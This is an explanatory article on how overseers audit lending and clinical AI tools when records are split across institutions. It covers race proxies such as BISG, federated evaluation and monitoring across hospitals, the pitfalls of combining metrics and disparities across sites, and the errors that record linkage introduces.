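US regulators have mostly used a proxy for race called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers developed to study health care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, adopted it for loans other than mortgages. A 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers used BISG in its analysis and ended in a $98 million settlement. Similar cases followed until 2016, along with a long argument about whether guesses at race could justify such penalties.

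The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains the method with a person named Smith who lives in California. In the census, 22.22% of Smiths are Black. Of all Black adults in the US, 6.03% live in California. Multiplying the two gives 1.34%. The same product for all six racial and ethnic groups adds up to 8.06%, and 1.34 ÷ 8.06 is 16.6%, the estimated chance that this Smith is Black. In symbols, for race *r*, surname *s* and place *g*:

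P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

In practice the CFPB used a much smaller area than a state, normally a census block group. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. Relatives who share a surname and live near each other violate that assumption.

The agency tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. It had already dropped 12% of the original sample, nearly all because their surnames weren't on the census list. The first three columns of figures show how strongly each proxy correlated with reported race (1 is perfect), and the last is calculated from the agency's counts:

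| Reported group | Surname only | Address only | BISG | Share of group with a BISG score of 80% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 88% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 73% |
| Hispanic | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 65% |
| Black | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 39% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | under 1% |

Surnames are a weak guide to whether an American is Black or white, so BISG relies heavily on the address. A Black applicant with a common surname in a mostly white neighbourhood will usually get a low estimated probability of being Black. For 12% of the 11,871 Black applicants, the estimate was below 10%.

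BISG also overestimated the total number of Black applicants: adding up everyone's probabilities gives 14,262, which is 20% too high. The CFPB suggests this is because mortgage applicants are whiter than the general population in the census. This difference matters for bounds as well as estimates, because the two-district calculation assumed that applicants had the same racial make-up as their districts. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) offers a way to estimate disparities from separate files even when their totals disagree.

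BISG ranked applicants very well by how likely they were to be Black, with an AUROC, the usual measure, of 0.954. But a good ranking doesn't guarantee that the disparity calculated from those scores is right, and an overseer needs it to be.

### Too large or too small

There are two common ways to turn the scores into a disparity. The *weighted* method counts a person with a 60% chance of belonging to B as 0.6 of a B applicant and 0.4 of an A applicant. The *threshold* method puts a person in a group if their score passes a cut-off and ignores the uncertainty after that. Applied to the invented lender, with district as the only proxy and a 50% cut-off, they give these leads for A:

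| B's share of districts 1 and 2 | Bounds | Weighted | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% and 0% | exactly 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 90% and 10% | 20 to 60 | 32 | 40 |
| 60% and 40% | −40 to 60 | 8 | 40 |

The threshold method gives 40 every time because it only compares the two districts. With an 80% cut-off, it would put nobody in either group in the last row.

The weighted method gives A a lead of 8 points by assuming that the lender treats everyone in the same district alike, which is what an audit is supposed to test. Suppose the lender favours A in both districts. In district 1 it approves 120 of A's 200 applicants and 130 of B's 300, and in district 2 it approves 285 of A's 300 and 165 of B's 200. A's approval rate is 81% and B's is 59%, so the true lead is 22 points. The totals for each district haven't changed, so the weighted method still gives 8.

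Real audits have both overstated and understated disparities. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) cites two studies of mortgage data in which BISG made disparities look larger than they were. One explanation, from *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), is that people whom a proxy confidently classes as Black tend to live in heavily Black neighbourhoods, which are often poorer, so their approval rate may be lower than that of Black applicants in general.

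The error went the other way in small-business lending. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that BISG understated the racial gap in loan approvals by 43%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives the rounded gaps as 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 with race inferred from photographs. The photographs are also a proxy, though probably a better one for this purpose. Greenwald and colleagues also found that BISG's errors are related to people's wealth. They estimate that regulating by self-identified race would increase lending to Black borrowers but also shift lending towards affluent areas.

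Regulators often use regression, which compares groups after adjusting for things like income. Xin and colleagues show that if an analyst treats guessed race as real in a regression, the figure for each guessed group is a mixture of the figures for the true groups inside it. Suppose Black drivers pay $100 a year more than white drivers for the same car insurance. If 80% of the people classed as Black are Black, and so are 5% of those classed as white, the measured gap is $75 ($80 − $5).

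That calculation assumes that misclassified people are typical of their group, and they often aren't. Xin and colleagues linked the self-reported race of North Carolina voters to car-insurance premiums for their ZIP codes. BISG's errors varied with the ZIP code's racial make-up and wealth, and they were still related to premiums after the usual adjustments, so the estimated disparity could be too small or too large.

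A more accurate proxy would help, but accuracy alone isn't enough. *STRATA* (2025), which introduces a rival to BISG, reports that BISG correctly classifies 85% of Florida voters but misses 99% of those in the "Other" category. It argues that developers should focus on errors that place minority applicants in the majority group. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) also tries to improve the guesses first, but acknowledges earlier findings that accurate proxies don't guarantee accurate disparity estimates.

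### Using surnames to correct the estimate

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) corrects the disparity estimate itself. Its method, BIRDiE, compares people in the same place who have different surnames.

Suppose that in one district the lender approves 42% of applicants with one surname, 90% of whom belong to B, and 58% of applicants with another surname, 10% of whom belong to B. If *a* and *b* are the two groups' approval rates in the district, then 0.1*a* + 0.9*b* = 0.42 and 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* = 0.58, which gives *a* = 60% and *b* = 40%. The weighted method would have assumed that the two rates were equal.

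This works only if surname makes no difference to the decision among people of the same race, in the same place and with the same other recorded characteristics. That assumption is plausible for many decisions. In a test on voter records, where the right answer was known, BIRDiE cut the error by up to 84%. McCartan and colleagues later used it on US tax records to estimate which racial groups benefit from the mortgage interest deduction.

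The assumption that surnames don't directly affect decisions is less plausible for the kind of discrimination an overseer may most want to catch. A loan officer who guesses ethnicity from names will treat a Hispanic applicant named Garcia worse than a Hispanic applicant named Miller, so the surname directly affects the decision. An automated system that never receives the name can't do this in the same way, although other inputs may carry some of the same information.

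Bounds don't need the assumption, but they may be too wide to be useful. Xin and colleagues note that researchers have since used bounds to study racial disparities in who gets a tax audit.

### Is a biased estimate better than none?

The main argument for proxies is that without them there would be no check at all. The CFPB said it used them because fair-lending analysis requires data on race, which most lenders can't collect. A banking trade magazine from The NewsLINK Group (2021) told lenders there was "practically no other choice". *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) defends proxies in health care as an "efficient and valid way of filling in gaps" while organisations gather self-reported data. It accepts that proxies add bias of their own and offers ways to correct for it.

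This argument is sound within limits. A regulator that supervises thousands of lenders has to decide which to examine, and a rough estimate is enough for that. The regulator can then pull individual files and interview staff. The CFPB described its proxy analysis as only one factor in its reviews.

The argument is much weaker when a regulator uses the estimate to clear a lender. If a lender treats group B worse within each district, the weighted method will understate the gap, so a small figure is poor evidence of fair treatment. A large figure from the weighted method is better evidence of a real gap, but a large figure from the threshold method may only reflect that some neighbourhoods are poorer than others. Xin and colleagues warn regulators against treating proxy race as a simple substitute for actual race.

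An April 2025 memo from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ruled out bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence. The agency then dropped *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a policy can be discriminatory because it harms one group more, even if nobody intended that. JD Supra's *CFPB’s 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* reports that the agency closed every open examination and investigation that relied on the theory. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a rule in force since July 2026 says that the main federal law on credit discrimination doesn't provide for disparate impact. Two civil rights and community groups sued over the change in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

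The federal audits would have ended even with better statistics, because the agency now looks for direct evidence of intent. But proxies still matter elsewhere. In *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations*, Steptoe expects state regulators and private plaintiffs to take over much of the work. It cites a settlement with a student lender that Massachusetts had accused of using AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and New York's guidance to insurers also allow the use of inferred race.

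These regulators will have to decide what an audit must disclose. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that readers need enough information about the missing labels to tell real harm to a subgroup from noise. For a proxy audit, that information should at least include the bounds. A reader who saw only a lead of 8 points might well consider it acceptable, without learning that the same records also fit a lead of 60 points for A or 40 for B.

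## Can a system be tested at many institutions without moving their records?

A horizontal split, where each institution has the same kinds of records about its own people, is easier to handle than the vertical split between lenders and the census. An overseer can use *federated evaluation* to learn how a tool performs at 30 hospitals without collecting their patient records. Each hospital runs the same test on its own records and sends out only the results.

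### From a definition to a result

MedPerf is an open platform for such tests, run by the non-profit MLCommons. The procedure that Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) describe in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* comes down to five steps:

1. A committee, which may include regulators, clinicians and patient representatives, defines the test: which patients count, how experts should label them and what to measure.
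2. The committee and the developers package their software in containers, which run the same way on different computers. One container converts a hospital's data to a common format and checks it. Another holds the model, and a third compares the model's predictions with the labels.
3. Each hospital downloads the containers and runs them on its own machines, if necessary without a network connection.
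4. The hospital inspects the results and decides whether to release them.
5. The platform combines the released results and shares them under the committee's rules.

Agreeing on the definitions can take a lot of work. Duke counted unplanned returns within 30 days, and if another hospital included planned returns, the two accuracy figures would measure different things. *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer platform, FL-Net, which ties every variable to a clinical concept and to rules about permitted values and units, and rejects values that break those rules. This would catch a blood test recorded in the wrong unit, but not a hospital that routinely records planned returns as unplanned.

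The hospitals also have to test the same thing. Duke set its red threshold to flag the top quarter of its own patients. A hospital with sicker patients that did the same would get a higher threshold, so a red score would mean something different there. The committee can avoid this by setting one threshold for all the hospitals.

Results reveal far less about patients than records do. The developer takes on more risk, because a copy of its model goes to every site, and Karargyris and colleagues had not yet added protection for models. They hoped that a standard contract would save time, since agreements to share patient data often take several months.

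The fourth step, in which hospitals approve the results, protects patients but also lets a hospital hold back an embarrassing figure. If the hospitals where a tool does worst send nothing, the combined figure will overstate the tool's performance. The overseer should at least publish a list of the hospitals that agreed to take part and note which ones didn't report.

Federated methods are still rare in practice. In federated learning, institutions train a model together without pooling their data. Süwer and colleagues cite a review of 612 health-care studies of this method, only 5.2% of which involved real clinical applications. The FL-Net team tested its system with simulated sites on a shared server and is now installing it at ten hospitals in nine countries.

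### Brain tumours at 32 institutions

The main exception is the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition for models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report the 2022 results in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. The organisers used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents, with scans from 2,625 patients. Twenty-four of the institutions had contributed no training data.

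The main measure was the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the combined size of the two outlines. A perfect match scores 1, and two experts outlining the same tumour score about 0.83 against each other. The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions, but it did worse at several, and it failed badly on some patients even at institutions whose scans it had trained on.

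The leading models scored about the same as one another at any one institution, but their scores varied much more between institutions. A buyer choosing among them would therefore have learned more from a test at its own hospital than from the overall ranking. A test at only two or three sites could easily have missed the institutions where the models performed poorly. The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model also varies between hospitals.

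The test took weeks to set up, mostly because the organisers had to fix problems on unfamiliar computers through log files, emails and video calls. Five institutions ran only some of the models, and the organisers left four out of the ranking because so many results were missing. Computing time was less of a problem, since one graphics processor could run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours.

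The labels were a more serious worry. After the challenge, 16 institutions were able to share the scans and expert outlines of 1,201 patients, and one of the organisers checked them. In 125 cases (10.4%) the outline had a major error. Some outlines were empty, and in 43 cases the expert had marked blood as tumour. Removing the faulty cases made no significant difference to the results. This may be because the training data contained the same kinds of error, in which case models scored higher for repeating the experts' mistakes.

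The organisers never saw the outlines of more than half the patients. As a partial remedy that works remotely, each hospital could list the patients whose expert outline least matches that of a strong earlier model, and have an expert review them. When Zenk and colleagues sorted patients this way, the worst-matching fifth contained 54% of the major errors. The reviewer would still have to decide, case by case, whether the outline or the model was wrong.

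The organisers could see where models failed but often not why, because the results came with few details about patients and scanners. An overseer with pooled records can investigate new questions later, such as whether the failures involve one make of scanner. In a federated test, each new question requires another round of software, approvals and waiting, so the committee should ask for such breakdowns from the start.

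### Which results add up

Once the results arrive, someone has to combine them, and the obvious method is often wrong. Suppose two hospitals test a readmission tool on 1,000 patients each:

| | Flagged | Flagged and returned | All who returned | PPV | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital 1 | 400 | 80 | 100 | 20% | 80% |
| Hospital 2 | 50 | 40 | 160 | 80% | 25% |
| Average of the two | | | | 50% | 53% |
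| All patients together | 450 | 120 | 260 | 27% | 46% |

The average PPV is nearly twice the true figure because it gives hospital 2's 50 flagged patients as much weight as hospital 1's 400. Weighting by total patients doesn't help, since both hospitals have the same number. PPV should be weighted by the number of flagged patients, and sensitivity by the number who returned. A hospital that releases those numbers may as well release the counts themselves, which the overseer can add up.

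Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026), in *FLAM*, divided image, land-cover and solar-power data among four participants in various uneven ways. They then compared the average of the participants' scores, weighted by number of records, with the score on the pooled data. For precision (another name for PPV), averaged over the categories in the data, the two differed by as much as 0.39. The errors were larger when the participants' scores differed more. The weighted average was always exact for accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, because the number of records is the right weight for it.

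In the FLAM method, each site sends quantities that can be added together, such as the number of correct and incorrect flags. The coordinator adds them up before calculating the measure, which gives exactly the same result as pooling the records. Some measures take two rounds. R², a measure for numerical predictions, depends on the average outcome across all sites, so the sites have to calculate that average first. The method assumes that every site runs the same fixed model.

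AUROC is harder because it compares pairs of patients, one who returned and one who didn't, and many pairs include patients from different hospitals. Suppose that at hospital 1 the tool gives a score of 30 to each of the 10 patients who returned and 10 to each of the 90 who didn't. At hospital 2, with the same numbers of patients, it gives 80 to those who returned and 60 to those who didn't. AUROC is a perfect 1 at both hospitals. But the 10 patients who returned at hospital 1 scored lower than the 90 who didn't return at hospital 2, so 900 of the 3,600 pairs are in the wrong order and the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

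The average can also be lower than the pooled figure. Suppose a tool gives every patient at hospital 1 a score of 10 and every patient at hospital 2 a score of 50. Ten of 100 patients return to the first hospital and 50 of 100 to the second. AUROC is 0.5 at each hospital but 0.74 for the pooled patients. The tool only distinguishes the hospital with sicker patients from the other, so it is useless to staff at either one. An overseer should ask for both the average and the pooled figure, because the pooled figure isn't always the better guide.

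Hospitals don't have to share individual scores to get a pooled AUROC. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) has each site divide the range of scores into bands and count the patients with and without the event in each band. The coordinator adds up the counts. If band *i* has *p*ᵢ patients with the event and *n*ᵢ without, and the totals are *P* and *N*, then:

AUROC ≈ Σ *p*ᵢ × (*n*₁ + … + *n*ᵢ₋₁ + ½*n*ᵢ) ÷ (*P* × *N*)

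Each patient with the event ranks above every patient without it in a lower band and counts as tied with those without it in the same band. Only the order within each band is uncertain, so narrower bands give a closer estimate.

In *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, Xu and Cormode (2025) use similar counts to estimate the whole curve that AUROC summarises. With about 100 points, the area between the true and estimated curves was often close to 0.001. The error stayed low when they added random noise to protect individuals. They also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the total across sites.

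Small counts cause more trouble. Schalk et al. (2022), in *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM*, used another method and got an AUROC of 0.688 without pooling, compared with 0.692 on the pooled data. That difference is small relative to the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 0.61 to 0.76. They also checked whether the predicted risks matched the real ones, but the coordinator had full information only for predicted risks up to 30%. Above that, the sites couldn't share all their data and the estimates were off. Staff usually act on high scores, so an overseer may most need to check the patients who have them.

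### Fair at every site, unfair overall

Disparities can't simply be averaged either. Suppose two lenders use the same AI system. Site 1 approves 80% of applicants from each group and site 2 approves 40% of each:

| | Group A: applicants | Group A: approved | Group B: applicants | Group B: approved | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site 1 | 900 | 720 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) | 0 |
| Site 2 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 900 | 360 (40%) | 0 |
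| Both | 1,000 | 760 (76%) | 1,000 | 440 (44%) | 32 points |

Neither lender treats the groups differently, but A's approval rate is 32 points higher overall because most of A applied to the lender that approves more people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The overall gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, because Site 2's applicants may have lower incomes, but the system may also use a stricter cut-off there for no good reason. An overseer would need the applicants' details and repayment records to find out, but wouldn't think to request them after seeing only that the gap within each lender was zero.

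*Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that local gaps in general place no limit on the overall gap. For any gap up to 100 points, there is a set of sites where no site has a gap but the overall gap is at least that large. The overall gap can also be zero when every site has a large one, so no fixed weighting of the local gaps will always give the overall gap.

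They do find a limit for sites with a similar mix of groups. If no local gap is larger than α, the overall gap is at most α + β, where β measures how much the mix varies. For approval rates, the ratio of A's applicants to B's at each site is divided by the same ratio for all sites together, and 1 is subtracted. β is the largest result, ignoring minus signs. In the example, the ratio is 9 at site 1 and 1 overall, so β is 8. That would allow a gap of 800 points, which is useless as a limit because a gap can't exceed 100 points. If the two sites had equal numbers of applicants, and A made up 52% at one and 48% at the other, β would be 0.083. With no local gaps, the overall gap could then be at most about 8 points, and local audits might be enough. The same limit works for gaps in sensitivity, with the ratio taken among people who had the event, but not for gaps in PPV.

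In *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, Hamman and Dutta (2023) separate disparity that appears both locally and overall from disparity that appears in only one of the two. They prove that removing every local gap also removes the overall gap if each site has the same mix of groups. They also show that local gaps can cancel out, using the example of a model that approves only men at one bank and only women at another. If the two banks are the same size and have the same mix of men and women, both groups have an overall approval rate of 50%, so an overseer who saw only the combined figures would miss the discrimination at each bank.

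An overseer therefore needs both the local and the overall gaps, and can calculate both from four counts per site: the number of applicants and the number of approvals in each group. For sensitivity, the counts are the people in each group who had the event and how many of them the system flagged. For PPV, they are the flagged people in each group and how many of them had the event. If a site releases only its gap, or only its two approval rates, the overseer can't calculate the overall gap.

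Some of these counts will be small, and privacy rules may hide them. When researchers search FL-Net for suitable patients, the software by default reports any count below 100 as zero and rounds larger counts up. If the two lenders did the same, B's 80 approvals at site 1 and A's 40 at site 2 would both become zero. Site 1 would seem to have refused everyone in B, and the overall gap would appear to be 36 points instead of 32. Marking such counts as hidden would be better, because the overseer would then know that each was between 0 and 99 and could calculate that A's lead was between 26 and 46 points.

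### Monitoring X-ray software at two NHS trusts

FeTS tested each model once. A hospital that has bought an AI product also needs to know whether it keeps working, and federated monitoring is meant to check this continuously. In September 2026, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues published a trial of one such system, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

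The team installed FAMOS at two large NHS trusts in Britain and used it to monitor two commercial products that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays. This was a simulation with old X-rays, 898 at site 1 and 564 at site 2. The images stayed at the trusts, and only summary results went to a shared dashboard. The system monitored three things:

| What FAMOS monitored | Site 1 | Site 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
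| Unusual images | 78 of 898 | Not reported |
| How often each product reported each abnormality | Mostly stable; shifts in three findings for one product and one for the other | Not reported |
| How often human readers accepted the AI's findings | No clear trend | Rose from about 70% to about 83% over ten sessions |

About 90% of the unusual images had a real problem, such as a badly positioned patient. But the team had set the threshold to flag just under a tenth of the images in any case, so the number 78 is weak evidence of whether site 1's images were unusually poor.

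The four shifts are also hard to interpret. Neither vendor updated its product during the study. FAMOS kept a separate chart for each finding, product and direction of change, each with about a 5% chance of a false alarm. With that many charts, some of the shifts may be due to chance. Others may reflect a change in the patients, since the charts adjusted only for age and sex.

The rise at site 2 could mean that readers had learned to trust a good product or that they had stopped checking a bad one. FAMOS used no confirmed diagnoses, so its results can't show which explanation is right. The sites also differed in staffing, with site 1 using mainly experienced radiographers in dedicated sessions and site 2 using more junior doctors who fitted the reviews around their clinical work.

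Two of the three results are missing for site 2 because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the team tried to extract the data after that. The data had never left the trust, so there was no central copy. Luis and colleagues recommend longer retention and automatic extraction. An overseer who relies on federated monitoring should settle how long data will be kept and how it will be extracted before monitoring starts, because an investigation may well begin more than a month after the event.

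Luis and colleagues conclude that federated monitoring is feasible and could give early warning of problems. The trial supports feasibility, at least for a simulation, because the software ran at both trusts and results reached the dashboard in an average of 20 seconds. It is weak evidence that monitoring could give early warning. All three signals are designed to detect something unusual or a change over time, so a product that had missed one lung cancer in three since it was installed could appear stable.

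### Patients who move between sites

More trusts wouldn't have given FAMOS the missing diagnoses. Federated evaluation suits horizontal splits but does nothing for vertical ones.

Suppose every hospital in North Carolina joined a federated test of Duke's readmission score. A patient leaves Duke with a red score and is later admitted to a hospital in another group. Duke's software counts a false alarm, while the other hospital's software finds an admission but no Duke score. The measured PPV is therefore still too low. Adding more hospitals only narrows the margin of error, which could make the wrong figure look more trustworthy.

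Likewise, a hundred lenders that don't record race can't measure a racial gap any better than one can. The hospitals could at least count the patients they admit who recently left another hospital, which would give bounds on the tool's sensitivity. But to learn whether Duke had flagged a patient who returned elsewhere, someone has to match that patient's records at the two hospitals.

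## What does matching one person's records add, and what errors does it bring?

Record linkage, the matching of one person's records across institutions, is easy if the records include the same unique number. The US has no national patient number, so American hospitals often have to rely on names, birth dates and addresses, which people change and clerks mistype.

*Exact matching* links two records only if the chosen fields are identical. With enough fields, it seldom links records from different people, but it misses many pairs that belong to the same person. For example, the demonstration data for Splink, free linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, lists one fictitious man as both Robert Alan, born on 24 June 1971, and Robert Allen, born on 24 May 1971. Exact matching on either full name or birth date would treat him as two people.

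### Weighing the evidence for a match

*Probabilistic matching* adds up the evidence from all the fields. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard theory in 1969. For each field, it uses the probability *m* that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and the probability *u* that it agrees when they belong to different people. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* describes *m* as a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. For birth dates, it suggests an *m* of about 98% and a *u* of about 0.01%, since a 30-year span contains some 10,000 possible birth dates.

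Each field then gets a weight:

- if it agrees: log₂(*m* ÷ *u*)
- if it disagrees: log₂((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*))

A weight of +1 doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person, and −1 halves them. A mismatch counts more in fields that clerks rarely get wrong. Splink's *Specifying and estimating a linkage model* notes that a mismatch on gender may be stronger evidence against a match than a mismatch on name.

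Suppose Robert Alan is in a hospital's records, Robert Allen is in a death register, and both records have the same postcode. The software treats surnames as agreeing if they differ by no more than two letters. Apart from the two for birth dates, the probabilities here are invented:

| Field | *m* | *u* | Result | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First name | 95% | 1% | Agrees | +6.6 |
| Surname | 97% | 1% | Agrees | +6.6 |
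| Birth date | 98% | 0.01% | Disagrees | −5.6 |
| Postcode | 80% | 0.1% | Agrees | +9.6 |
| Total | | | | +17.2 |

The software also has to allow for how unlikely a match was to begin with. If the register has 10,000 people and one of them is the patient, the starting odds for any pair are 1 to 9,999, which is a weight of −13.3. Adding this to the pair's weight leaves 3.9, so the probability of a match is 2^3.9 ÷ (1 + 2^3.9), or 94%.

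Someone then has to choose a cut-off. *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model* (Winkler, 2000) describes Fellegi and Sunter's rule, which sorts pairs into links, non-links and possible links, and leaves the possible links undecided. For given error rates, the rule keeps the undecided group as small as possible. A clerk can then review the undecided pairs, such as the two Roberts.

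If Robert had moved house between the two records, the postcode would count against a match (−2.3) and the probability of a match would fall from 94% to 0.4%. The software can also give a high probability of a match to records from two different people. Twin brothers who live together share a surname, birth date and postcode, so with these weights the software would put the chance that they are the same man above 99.9%. Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, but they aren't independent within a family.

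### Matching on codes instead of names

Custodians that don't want to show each other names can agree on a secret key and use it to turn each person's details into a code (a *keyed hash*). The same details always produce the same code, and working out the details from the code is impractical without the key. A third party without the key can then compare the codes without learning anyone's name.

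The drawback is that Alan and Allen produce completely different codes, so the software can find only exact matches. A common remedy is to encode small pieces of each name. If an underscore marks the start and end, Alan splits into the pairs _a, al, la, an and n_, and Allen into _a, al, ll, le, en and n_. They share three pairs, which gives a similarity of 2 × 3 ÷ (5 + 6), or about 0.55. The software uses each pair to change a few positions in a long row of zeros to ones (a *Bloom filter*), so similar names produce similar rows. But the rows for common names appear often, so someone with a large file may be able to guess which row means Smith. Clerks also find it harder to settle doubtful matches when they can't see the names.

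### When matching fails more often for one group

Matching errors can make two groups with the same rate appear to differ. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, and 100 people (10%) in each group have a heart attack. An auditor matches both groups to a file of heart attacks and counts anyone without a match as not having had one. If the matching works for 95% of group A and 80% of group B, the auditor finds 95 heart attacks in A and 80 in B, and reports rates of 9.5% and 8%.

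An AI tool's apparent accuracy would also differ between the groups. If the tool flagged 200 people in each group and 60 of each 200 had a heart attack, its true PPV would be 30% in both, but the auditor would report 28.5% for A and 24% for B. Matching errors can also hide a real disparity. If B's true heart-attack rate were about 12%, the auditor would report 9.5% for both groups.

Match rates probably vary by income and ethnicity, because the causes of failed matches are more common in some groups. Splink's list includes moving house, temporary addresses, changes of name, and estimated birth dates that clerks enter as 1 January. Tenants tend to move more often than homeowners, refugees are more likely to have an estimated birth date, and a name from another alphabet may have several English spellings. The size of the difference depends on the files and the method, so auditors should measure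 it in each audit.

Counting failed matches requires a list of people who should all match. A file of heart attacks won't work, because a patient may be missing from it either because they didn't have one or because the matching failed. But every insured patient should be on the insurer's membership list, so an auditor can match to that list first and count the failures in each group. The auditor could then leave out the unmatched people, which gives the correct 10% for both groups if unmatched people have heart attacks at the same rate as everyone else. Without that assumption, A's rate could be anywhere from 9.5% to 14.5% and B's anywhere from 8% to 28%.

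False matches cause a different error by adding someone else's heart attack to a healthy patient's record. That event usually has little to do with the patient's score, so a good tool tends to look worse than it is. A lower cut-off for accepting matches finds more true matches but also lets in more false ones. An auditor can repeat the analysis with several cut-offs to see whether the verdict changes.

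### Child-abuse scores and hospital injuries

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an AI tool to help staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Its developers trained it on child-welfare records linked to data from other social services. The tool predicts whether the authorities will place a child in foster care, and *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* reports an AUROC of 0.78 for it. But the child-welfare agency has a large say in those placements, so a tool that had only learned the agency's habits, including any bad ones, could also score well.

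Vaithianathan and colleagues therefore looked for evidence from outside the agency. In a 2020 study, they took children whom callers had reported and matched them to injury records from a children's hospital in Pittsburgh. Children with high scores had more injuries, which suggests that the tool detects some real danger and doesn't merely predict what the agency will do.

The injury records can't show how much of that danger was abuse. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) examined 260,294 admissions of children under five to English hospitals with a fracture or a head or neck injury. The hospitals had coded only 3.2% as related to maltreatment. Some abuse goes unrecognised, but most injuries are probably accidents. Poorer children may have more accidents and more contact with the social services that supply the tool's data, so poverty could explain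 part of the link between scores and injuries. Injury records also miss much neglect, because it often causes no injury.

Health records alone are also a weak guide to maltreatment. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a model that used only insurance claims for children aged 10 and under. It identified 98.5% of cases of abuse or neglect but also flagged more than 90% of the other children. Its AUROC was 0.62. The Allegheny tool's figure is for a different outcome, so the difference between the two doesn't measure the value of linking records.

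### Mortgage refusals and credit scores

In the Allegheny study, the added records supported the tool, but in US mortgage lending they weakened a case against lenders. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes an analysis by The Markup, a news organisation, of 2,433,071 applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase loans. The regression had 17 variables, including race, income, debt relative to income, and loan size relative to the home's value. The Markup reported that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to refuse Black applicants as similar white applicants.

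The figure of 1.8 is a ratio of odds, which is slightly larger than the ratio of refusal rates. If lenders refused 8% of white applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 would mean they refused about 13.5% of similar Black applicants. Industry groups objected that The Markup had left out credit scores. The Markup could not include them because lenders report the scores to the CFPB, which keeps them out of the public file to protect applicants' privacy.

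Three Federal Reserve economists had access to the confidential file for 2018 and 2019. Nobody had to match names, because lenders had already attached a credit score to each application. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, report how the gap between Black and white refusal rates shrank as they added variables:

| Variables in the comparison | Gap in refusal rates |
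| --- | --- |
| None | 11.6 points |
| County, month, loan amount, income and whether there was a co-applicant | 8.4 |
| Credit score added | 5.0 |
| Debt relative to income and loan relative to home value added | 3.2 |
| Lender added | 2.7 |

Adding the credit score made a large difference, but debt might have accounted for part of it if the economists had added debt first. The Markup had already included debt and home value, so the table can't show how much credit scores would have lowered its figure of 1.8. The samples also differ, because the economists included refinancing and government-backed loans.

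Their main analysis used nearly nine million applications that had also gone through one of three automated underwriting systems, which don't use race when recommending whether to approve a loan. The gap fell from 9.1 points to 2.0 points after they accounted for the variables above and the system's recommendation. The group closest to The Markup's was conventional home-purchase loans small enough for government-backed companies to buy. The remaining gap in that group was 1.5 points, which is sizable given that lenders refused only 5.1% of these applicants overall.

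The economists argue that even 2 points overstates how differently lenders treat Black applicants. The confidential file still lacked applicants' cash reserves, time in their current job, and how well they could document their income. The underwriting systems had some of this information, and they were 1.5 points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for white applicants who looked the same in the file. Racial gaps tended to be largest at lenders that were strict with white applicants and were close to zero at the least strict lenders. This suggests that strict rules on factors missing from the file, such as savings, explain part of the remaining gap.

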